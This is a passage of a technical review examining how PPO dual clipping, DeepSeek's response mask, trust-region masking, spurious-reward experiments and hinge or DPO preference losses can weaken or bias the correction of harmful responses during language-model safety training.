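Suppose a harmful token has an advantage of $-1$ and its probability has quadrupled. The inner minimum is $-4$, as in PPO, and the floor $cA_t$ is $-3$. The maximum is therefore $-3$, which does not depend on the ratio, so the token gets no correction from that sample. At a ratio of 2.9 the floor has no effect, and the correction is 2.9 times as strong as at a ratio of 1. The correction therefore grows with the ratio until the ratio reaches 3, where it drops to zero. *UP* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives that a penalised token has a gradient only while its ratio is between 0.8 and 3.

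Since no probability can exceed 1, the floor matters only for tokens whose probability at sampling was below one third. A token that started at 0.40 can reach a ratio of at most 2.5. Dual clipping therefore affects penalised tokens that were fairly unlikely at sampling and have since become much more likely, for example from 0.01 to 0.04.

Dual clipping adds a floor because PPO puts no upper limit on the gradient for penalised tokens whose probability has risen. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the token counts fifty times as much as one whose probability has not changed. Ye and colleagues ran their system on 600,000 processor cores, with separate machines playing the game and updating the policy, so the training data came from many versions of the policy. They argue that the huge probability ratios in such data add unbounded variance and make it hard for training to converge.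 Their agents won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but the ablations covered other parts of the system, so these results give little evidence of how much dual clipping contributed.

Fan and colleagues did observe an exploding gradient, but for rewarded tokens. When they removed the upper clip limit while training a 14-billion-parameter model, training became unstable after about 80 steps and the gradient's size reached $10^{13}$. A penalised token seems less likely to cause such an explosion, because its gradient pushes its ratio back down.

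Dual clipping is still in use. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate websites from screenshots. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) uses it to train models with compressed reasoning, and *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) includes it among methods for recommender systems. All three set $c$ to 3.

A developer can limit a gradient without setting it to zero. CISPO, which clips the weight on the gradient, would still correct the token whose probability quadrupled, with a weight of 1.2. Dual clipping loses the whole correction only because it limits the objective, which becomes constant at the limit and so has no gradient.

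### DeepSeek's mask on whole responses

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a gate that removes entire responses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies the clipped term of every token in response $i$ by

$$M_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{A}_i < 0 \ \text{ and } \ \dfrac{1}{|y_i|}\displaystyle\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)} > \delta \\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

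Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\delta$ is a threshold, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the generating program reported.

The old probability is in the numerator, so the logarithm is positive when the current policy gives a token a lower probability than before. The mask therefore removes bad responses whose tokens have become less likely on average. A bad response that has become more likely has a negative average, so the mask keeps it. Dual clipping does the opposite, blocking corrections to tokens that have become more likely.

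For safety, this is the better side to gate, because much of the correction has usually already happened. But the average can hide a token that still needs correcting. Suppose a harmful response has 200 tokens and $\delta$ is 0.1. The first token, which commits the model to answering, has risen in probability from 0.20 to 0.40, while each of the others has lost 12% of its probability. The average logarithm is 0.124, which exceeds $\delta$, so the mask removes the whole response. PPO alone would have corrected the first token with a weight of 2.

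An average above 0.1 also means that this exact sequence of 200 tokens has become at least $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times less likely. But the model may still give the same harmful instructions in other words, and continuing the correction then requires fresh samples of those wordings.

Rounding differences between the two programs can also trigger the mask. Sampling favours tokens to which the generating program gives a higher probability than the training program does, so the expected average is slightly positive even before any update. If the mismatch is large enough, the mask could remove a harmful response that training has not yet begun to correct.

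*DeepSeek-V3.2* justifies the mask by arguing that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while bad responses far from its current behaviour can mislead or destabilise training. It reports better stability in some training scenarios but gives no figures. DeepSeek trains reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in a single reinforcement learning stage, so the mask probably applies to safety prompts too. The KL penalty still applies to masked responses.

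Other experiments give the mask some support. When Fan and colleagues removed both the clip and the ratio from the objective, training collapsed within 25 steps. It stayed stable when they did this only for rewarded tokens and kept the clipped term for penalised ones. The version that collapsed did not use the ratio, so exploding ratios cannot have caused the collapse. More likely, training kept lowering the probability of tokens it had already pushed down a long way. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) likewise treats penalised tokens with low ratios as a warning of collapse.

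However, *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) found that more aggressive clipping of penalised tokens that had drifted far from the sampling policy did not make training more stable. On balance, there is moderate evidence for limiting further penalties on tokens whose probability has already fallen, and much less for leaving penalised tokens uncorrected when their probability has risen, as dual clipping does.

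### When a large ratio is only noise

The best argument for ignoring a large ratio is that it may not reflect any change in the model. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept that PPO is right to penalise a bad action that has really become more likely. But they point out that the generating and training programs can compute very different probabilities for the same token in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model selects, and PPO would then make a massive correction even though the action had not become more likely.

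Their example is a token with a probability of 0.9 in the generating program and 0.001 in the training program, and they put the ratio at about 900. The ratio is actually about 0.001, at which PPO's gradient for a penalised token is zero. The example works only if the two probabilities are swapped.

Li and colleagues' method, TRM, compares the two programs' full probability distributions at every position in a response. If the KL divergence at any position exceeds a threshold, TRM drops the whole response, whether it was good or bad, because errors accumulate along a response. With 4,096 tokens and a divergence of up to 0.0001 per token, the classical bound on the error in the training objective is 1,677, although the largest possible reward is 1. Their own bound, under somewhat stronger assumptions, is 4.1, which is much lower but still above 1. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires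 the divergence to stay within the threshold in every context the model can reach, and in that case the mask removes nothing.

The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. Compared with using the ratio without a clip, PPO's clip widened the gap between the two programs and lowered the score on AIME 2025. TRM kept the gap small and the score rising. A looser threshold and a looser limit on the average divergence each failed alone but worked together. This is decent evidence that the mismatch matters. However, the model was not a mixture of experts, so the experiments did not test the most dramatic source of noise. They also did not measure what share of large ratios was noise.

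Even if a ratio of 900 is pure noise, the response still scored badly, so lowering its probability is right and only the size of the correction is wrong. Capping the weight would fix the size and keep the correction, whereas TRM drops the response altogether. TRM also drops long responses more often. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, it drops 2% of responses with 200 tokens and 33% of those with 4,000. Training would therefore do less to correct a safety problem that appears mainly in long agent sessions, although Li and colleagues propose variants that remove this length bias.

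Developers can also reduce the noise at its source. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes recording which subnetworks the model used during generation and making it use the same ones during training. DeepSeek found this crucial for stability, and unlike a mask, it does not discard any responses.

### Strengthening the correction instead

*Directional-Clamp PPO* (Karpel, Sabach and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to dual clipping. The paper reports that PPO often moves an action's probability in the wrong direction, because mini-batches are small and advantage estimates are noisy. During training on simulated robot tasks, more than a third of the penalised actions had become more likely than when they were sampled, and about 6% had risen by more than the clip range.

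Their method, DClamp-PPO, makes the objective steeper for these actions. For a negative advantage, it adds a third term to PPO's minimum:

$$\big(\alpha \rho_t - (\alpha - 1)(1 + \beta)\big) A_t$$

This term takes over once the ratio passes $1+\beta$ and multiplies the slope by $\alpha$. They used $\alpha = 3$ and set $\beta$ equal to the clip range. With a clip range of 0.2, an advantage of $-1$ and a ratio of 4, the new term is $-9.6$, compared with $-4$ in PPO. A matching term applies to rewarded actions that have become less likely.

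The table shows how strongly each method corrects a penalised token, relative to a token with a ratio of 1:

| Method | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| PPO with dual clipping, $c = 3$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CISPO, upper limit 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| DClamp-PPO, $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Karpel and colleagues compared DClamp-PPO with PPO and two variants on seven tasks, with five random seeds each. The share of penalised actions whose probability had risen past the limit fell from 6.2% to 4.1%. Final average returns were 38% higher than PPO's on one task, 26% higher on two others, and within 3% on the remaining four. The overall share of wrong-way moves hardly changed, and applying the steeper slope to even the smallest wrong-way moves worsened performance. The researchers suggest that occasional wrong-way moves may help exploration.

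These results show that a stronger correction can help when the ratio reflects a real change in the policy. The policies were small networks, and the same library ran and trained them, so rounding differences were probably negligible. When mismatched programs run and train a large language model, the same slope would triple the effect of any noise in the ratio. DClamp-PPO would therefore be risky for language models unless developers first removed most of the mismatch.

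### How long the correction is missing

When each batch uses fresh data, dual clipping masks a penalised token only briefly. If the probability of a harmful opening token rises from 0.01 to 0.04 during one batch, its ratio starts again at 1 in the next. The token also now appears in about 28% of groups of eight responses, up from 8%, so training has more opportunities to penalise it.

Old data prolongs the period in which dual clipping blocks the correction. Many systems train asynchronously, with some machines generating responses while others update the policy, so the responses may be several versions old when training uses them. Bai and colleagues allow a lag of up to two versions, and report that another system, AReaL, allows four for programming and eight for mathematics. Until responses from a newer policy arrive, the token whose probability quadrupled keeps its ratio of 4 and its correction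 stays blocked. If new responses keep arriving, the blocking must eventually end, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a token whose probability tripled with every new set of responses would go from 0.01 to 0.81 in four rounds, and from there its ratio could not reach 3.

PPO's lower limit also delays corrections when responses come from older policies. Suppose every response is two versions old, and a harmful token's probability falls exactly to the limit whenever its gradient is active. The first batch lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.40. The next two batches still come from policies that gave it 0.50, so they cannot lower it further. The fourth batch lowers it to 0.32. At this rate, the probability takes 52 batches to fall below 0.01, compared with 18 when every batch is fresh and 154 when responses are eight versions old.

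Bai and colleagues avoid most of this delay by splitting the ratio in two:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{start}}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the policy at the start of the current update. They clip only the second factor. If a harmful token had a probability of 0.10 at sampling and has 0.07 now, the undivided ratio is 0.7 and PPO gives it no gradient. With the split, the clipped factor starts at 1 and the correction continues with a weight of 0.7. In their test, the undivided ratio triggered the clip about twice as often at the start, and the training reward improved much more slowly.

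The split does not help with dual clipping, because the dual-clip floor applies to the whole term, including the first factor. If the token's probability has risen from 0.01 at sampling to 0.04 at the start of the update and the advantage is $-1$, the term is already $-4$, so a floor of $-3$ blocks the correction from the first step onward.

*BAPO* (2025) found that GRPO clipped more tokens as its data became older, while entropy fell faster and training became less stable. Rare tokens are affected most, according to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), because their ratios vary more. The same paper compared a clipped update spread over several steps with a single step on fresh data. The gradients were similar in size, but their directions differed by about 47 degrees.

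Removing clipping altogether can reduce accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with 32 consecutive updates per batch. With a clipped ratio, the model reached about 53% accuracy, matching training on fresh data, while the versions without clipping scored 3.5 to 6.3 points lower. But old data can still reduce accuracy when clipping is used. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell for all three algorithms it tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. For safety training, fresher responses therefore look like a better remedy than looser clipping.

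These studies measured stability, game results, robot returns, and accuracy or success on tasks such as mathematics and web browsing. None measured harmful behaviour, so it is unknown whether dual clipping or masking leaves a language model more harmful. Developers could find out by training models on the same harmful prompts with and without each method, counting the harmful answers, and recording how often the method blocked a correction.

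They would also need to check that the gate was working. *Probe the Harness* (2026) describes experiments in which the recorded share of clipped tokens was exactly zero on every update, even though the data was old. The clip never acted because the ratio used recomputed old probabilities.

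## Random rewards and the bias of clipping

Clipping can block corrections, and it may also bias the model towards particular behaviour. Researchers have looked for this bias by training models on random rewards. These rewards carry no information about which responses are good, so any consistent change in behaviour must come from another part of the training, possibly the clip.

### Gains from random rewards

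Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and varied only the rule that decided whether a response got a reward of 1 or 0. They tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| A response gets a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
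|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer is the one the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a wrong answer that the original model favoured | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards also raised scores by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. Models from other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, hardly improved or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model.

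Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. The Llama models never wrote code, and one OLMo model wrote it 98% of the time but was more accurate without it, so neither had a useful habit to strengthen.

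Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. A prompt of meaningless placeholder Latin raised it to 68.8%, about two points below the result of training on random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised evaluations, and listed *Spurious Rewards* first among the discrepancies. Much of the 21.4-point gain therefore probably reflects a low starting score.

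### How a clip could favour likely tokens

Under a random reward, the advantage $A$ is independent of the response and averages zero. Without a clip, the expected gradient is therefore zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \,\nabla_\theta \rho] = \mathbb{E}[A]\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \rho] = 0$$

This also requires $A$ to be independent of the ratio $\rho$, which is plausible here because each response was used in only one of the eight updates per batch.

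The clip removes the gradient from rewarded tokens above the upper limit and from penalised tokens below the lower one. Let $\mu = P(A>0)\,\mathbb{E}[A \mid A>0]$. Since $A$ averages zero, the negative advantages contribute exactly $-\mu$. The expected gradient for a token is then

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

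With advantages of $+1$ and $-1$ at even odds and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the gradients with respect to the token's log-probability are:

| Ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

On average, the clip pulls a token that has left the range back towards its old probability. Shao and colleagues argue that this pull favours tokens that were already likely. A token with an old probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, so the clip can only pull it up, which happens if its probability falls below 0.68. If the old probability is 0.02, the clip pulls the token down once it passes 0.024.

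This argument treats each token separately, although the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a model can open its answer in only two ways, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and updates on other examples shift five percentage points between them. If the rare opening rises to 0.20, its ratio is 1.33 and the clip pulls it down. If it falls to 0.10, its ratio is 0.67 and the clip pulls it up. The common opening stays within the limits in both cases. The expected gradient with respect to the rare opening's logit has size $\mu p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that opening's current probability. With $\mu = 0.5$, the size is 0.08 after the rise and 0.045 after the fall. If both shifts are equally frequent, the average push is about 0.018 towards the common opening. The proposed bias therefore exists in this example, but it is weak and acts only after a ratio has left the range.

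Here, the upper limit keeps the probability of the rare opening low, while the lower limit helps it recover. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in theory and in experiments with random rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Training without the clip

Shao and colleagues then disabled the clip by removing it from the loss, enlarging the mini-batches, or shrinking the batches. The last two changes meant that each batch gave a single update, so every ratio stayed at 1. On average, none of these versions improved on MATH-500, while runs with the clip improved consistently. The average probability of the sampled tokens also rose only with the clip.

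The comparison is weaker than it looks. Without the clip in the loss, results varied enormously between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. The other two versions were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates.

The run with a 0.1% chance of reward is also hard to explain by clipping. A group of 16 contains a reward only 1.6% of the time, so a batch of 64 problems has about one group with any gradient. When the model trains on that group, it has usually barely changed since sampling, unless the optimiser is carrying momentum from earlier batches. Clipping would therefore have little effect, yet accuracy still rose.

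Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and got the opposite result. Their runs without the clip often improved, and some with the clip got worse. They also tried limits of 0.1 and 0.15, and the runs that succeeded ended near 70% whatever the limit. They say the only difference was the prompt, because Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to box the final answer. But *Spurious Rewards* describes using Qwen's default prompt, which contains that instruction, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Results vary so much between seeds that chance could explain a good part of the disagreement.

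Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping has too little influence for the model to learn anything from it. In their runs, it was active on no more than 0.2% of tokens. They prove that, at their settings, the unclipped objective for a response is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

This bound is inconclusive because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of responses. A correction one seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would match that total after about 290 responses ($17^2$). The real correction is less consistent, and 17 is only a lower limit on the ratio, so the effect of clipping could still be negligible. The runs that improved without a clip are better evidence against clipping as the explanation, because they show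 that it isn't necessary for the gains, though it may still contribute to them.

### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 test during its original training. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model reproduced the missing text of any problem.

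They then built a test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five calculation steps, and separately on 700 with ten. Rewarding correct answers raised performance steadily, past the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

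There is very strong evidence that Qwen memorised MATH-500, and good but less direct evidence that this explains the gains. The second is less direct because random arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. For example, writing code that the model can't run may help less with long calculations. Most of the gain disappears on AIME 2025, which fits both explanations.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. But it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show.

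Memorisation and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues argue that the tokens of a memorised answer already have high probabilities, so the clip favours them. In the ten-step arithmetic, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, and random updates rarely move it outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6, so the clip has almost no effect.

### Entropy and model strength

Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell in the runs with the clip and rose in those without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of each kind, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder AIME problems with the clip, entropy fell again but accuracy fluctuated without improving. Making a model more likely to give the answers it already favours should help only if those answers tend to be right.

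They propose that a model's strength determines whether it benefits from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply, a type of failure that clipping is meant to prevent. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

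The Llama result shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes Llama as free of reported contamination in one place but elsewhere says that this model's base and teacher were both contaminated on MATH-500.

Their mathematical account of model strength explains less than they suggest. It measures how much advantage the correct responses in a group lose when random rewards replace correct ones. With $n$ correct responses among $G$, the loss has

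$$\text{mean } \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 responses, the variance falls from 1 when eight are correct to 0.44 when 14 are, which is consistent with the smoother training of stronger models. But for every $n$, the mean loss equals the advantage that correct rewards would have given. Random rewards therefore give correct responses no advantage on average, even in a strong model, so the account doesn't show why accuracy should rise.

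It is still unclear why random rewards can raise test scores. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues presents clipping bias as the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, lists clipping, memorisation and model strength as competing explanations. It does not choose between them because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The best-supported part of the clipping account is that clipping makes the model more confident in what it already does. It is much less certain that clipping contributes to the higher test scores.

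### What this could mean for safety training

These experiments suggest that a gate meant only to keep training stable can shift behaviour towards what the model already does. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 85% of the time and otherwise refuses. If the rewards on that request were pure noise, the drift in the two-opening example would favour compliance, or refusal if the percentages were reversed. None of the experiments counted harmful answers, so they give no direct result about safety.

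A working safety reward should easily overcome this drift. If refusals score 1 and harmful answers 0, GRPO's expected push towards refusal in the first model is about 0.36, roughly 20 times the drift of 0.018. The drift matters more when the reward doesn't distinguish between the responses to a prompt. For example, a safety judge might give eight equally harmful answers scores that differ only by random hundredths of a point. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns those small differences into advantages of the usual size. The model gets no useful correction, and the clip may make its most common harmful answer more likely.

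Experiments on mathematics prompts are a weak basis for predicting how far such a drift would go on safety prompts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematics problems. When the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the model hardly improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, another mathematics benchmark.

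The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a control. A safety team could train copies of its model on the same harmful prompts with random rewards, using several seeds. If refusals rose as much in those copies as in the real run, the safety reward would account for little of the increase.

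## Hinge losses on preference pairs

PPO and GRPO train on responses that a recent version of the model produced. Another common approach uses a fixed set of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In safety training, the preferred response might be a refusal and the rejected one a set of harmful instructions. The loss depends on the margin, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. A hinge loss stops training on a pair once its margin is large enough.

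### SLiC-HF

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, proposed a loss of this kind as a simpler alternative to PPO. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it is

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term is the ranking hinge, and $\delta$ is the required margin, set to 1 in the paper. The second term keeps the model close to its starting point through supervised training on a target response $y_{\text{ref}}$. The target can come from the original training data or be the best-ranked of the model's own samples.

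Write $m$ for the margin. The gradient of the hinge is

$$\begin{cases} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) & \text{if } m < \delta \\ 0 & \text{if } m > \delta \end{cases}$$

The hinge loss applies a gradient of the same strength to every pair below the required margin, however badly the model ranks it. Once a pair exceeds the margin, only the supervised term remains. That term raises the probability of the target response at the expense of all other responses combined, but it doesn't specifically lower the probability of the rejected one.

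The experiments tested SLiC-HF on summarising Reddit posts. A separate ranking model preferred a 770-million-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 45% of the time before SLiC-HF and 86% afterwards. Further supervised training on the model's best samples reached only 65%. Human raters preferred the SLiC-HF summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time, but the SLiC-HF summaries were slightly longer, and the two models did about equally well at equal length. SLiC-HF also needed only a quarter of the memory PPO used for model weights. These results made the hinge a credible alternative to PPO, but they don't cover harmful responses.

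### Gradient weights of the hinge, DPO and IPO

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), the best-known method for training on pairs, uses a logistic loss. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses a squared one:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(m - m_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin under a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family of losses that differ in the convex function they apply to the margin.

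The slope of that function is the weight with which a pair pushes its two responses apart. The table assumes that $m_{\text{ref}}$ is zero, that DPO's $\beta$ is 1, and that the hinge and IPO both have a target margin of 1:

| Margin | Hinge | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 | −8 |

When the margin exceeds the target, IPO's weight turns negative and training narrows the margin again. This prevents the margin from growing without limit, but it also makes a well-suppressed harmful response more likely again relative to the preferred one.

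Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −2 and the rejected one −4. The margin is 2, which is enough to make the hinge loss zero, but the model still produces the rejected response in about 1.8% of samples ($e^{-4}$). DPO would continue to correct it with a weight of 0.12.

The rejected response can be far more common than that. The two probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so a margin of $\delta$ guarantees only that the rejected response has a probability of at most $1/(1+e^{\delta})$, which is 27% for $\delta = 1$. Lowering this bound to 1% would require a margin of about 4.6.

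DPO still gives some weight to pairs with large margins, but that weight has less effect than it seems. With $\beta = 1$, if each step widened the margin by exactly its weight, going from 0 to 2 would take about 8 steps and going from 2 to 7 about 1,100. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight decline more gradually. At the common value of 0.1, the logistic factor, which is multiplied by $\beta$ to give the weight, falls only from 0.50 at a margin of 0 to 0.45 at a margin of 2.

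How strict a hinge is also depends on the units of its margin. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori et al., 2024) applies several preference losses to safety data, including the hinge $\max(0, 1 - \beta(m - m_{\text{ref}}))$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this loss reaches zero only when the margin is 10 above the reference model's, so the odds between the two responses must change by a factor of about 22,000. A hinge on safety pairs can therefore be stricter than one that requires a margin of 1 on raw log-probabilities. Preference training raised the safety score of Falcon 11B from 57.64% to 99.90%, as measured by an automated safety classifier, but reduced its general ability, particularly in mathematics.

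Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, use the average log-probability per token. Their required margin of 0.4 sounds small, but for two responses of 100 tokens each it amounts to a difference of 40 in total log-probability. The share of pairs with zero gradient rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of a 467-step run, and the model still reached its best performance. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general instructions:

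| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 24.1 | 65.1 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 22.3 | 62.6 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 30.2 | 72.4 |
| RePO | 46.7 | 30.4 | 73.6 |

SimPO has the same per-token margin as RePO but uses a logistic loss, so comparing them isolates the hinge's effect fairly well. RePO did slightly better for all three models, so SLiC-HF's weaker results probably come from something else, such as its lack of length normalisation. An intermediate required margin worked best, and lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 during training also worked well. These results are good evidence that dropping easy pairs doesn't hurt general quality. For safety, however, a pair should count as easy only if the harmful response has become very rare, and neither benchmark tests that.

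Measuring the margin against a reference model can also weaken or stop training on a pair while the model still prefers the harmful response. Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to give the harmful response as the refusal, so $m_{\text{ref}}$ is about −3, and training raises the margin to −1. The harmful response is still 2.7 times as likely, but the margin is now 2 above the reference. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's weight on the pair has fallen to 0.12 and a reference-based hinge has zero gradient. Yuan, Yu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. They replace $m_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, m_{\text{ref}})$, which raises DPO's weight in this example to 0.73. The problem affects exactly the pairs on which the reference model preferred the harmful response, so their fix looks especially useful for safety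 training.

### Why both probabilities can move the same way

All these losses specify only the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Log-probabilities of −2 and −4, −5 and −7, and −0.2 and −2.2 all give a margin of 2, but the model produces the rejected response in 1.8%, 0.09% and 11% of samples respectively.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyse how a training step divides the change between the two responses. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. After one small step on a pair,

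$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx C\,(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx C\,(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times the weight from the loss. The change in each response depends on the gradient of the other, an effect they call gradient entanglement. The margin never shrinks to first order, but both probabilities can rise or fall together, as these examples with $C = 1$ show:

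| $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | +4 | −4 | +8 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The last row is a direct safety failure, because the loss improves while the harmful response becomes more likely.

The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ tends to be large when the two responses share many words. Yuan and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short texts. The probability of the correct label rose when the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", but fell when the same words followed both labels. A longer shared ending made it fall further.

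SLiC-HF's supervised term changes this balance. In tests on summaries, SLiC-HF consistently made the preferred response more likely, while DPO tended to make both responses less likely. But formulas in the same paper imply that extra weight on the preferred response makes it harder for the rejected one to fall. If the supervised term trains on the preferred response with $\lambda = 0.5$, the rejected response's change in the last row of the table rises from +1 to +3.5. After the hinge closes, the supervised term alone still adds 2.5 to the log-probability of the rejected response and 4.5 to that of the preferred one. The margin grows, so the hinge stays closed. The rejected response can therefore become more likely after the term meant to suppress it has switched off, though its probability can't exceed 27% while the margin is above 1.

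### Likelihood displacement and lost refusals

When the preferred response loses probability, other responses must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability goes to responses with a similar meaning, but they found that it can also go to responses with the opposite meaning.

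In their simplest experiment, they used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and words such as "yes" and "Yeah" again gained.

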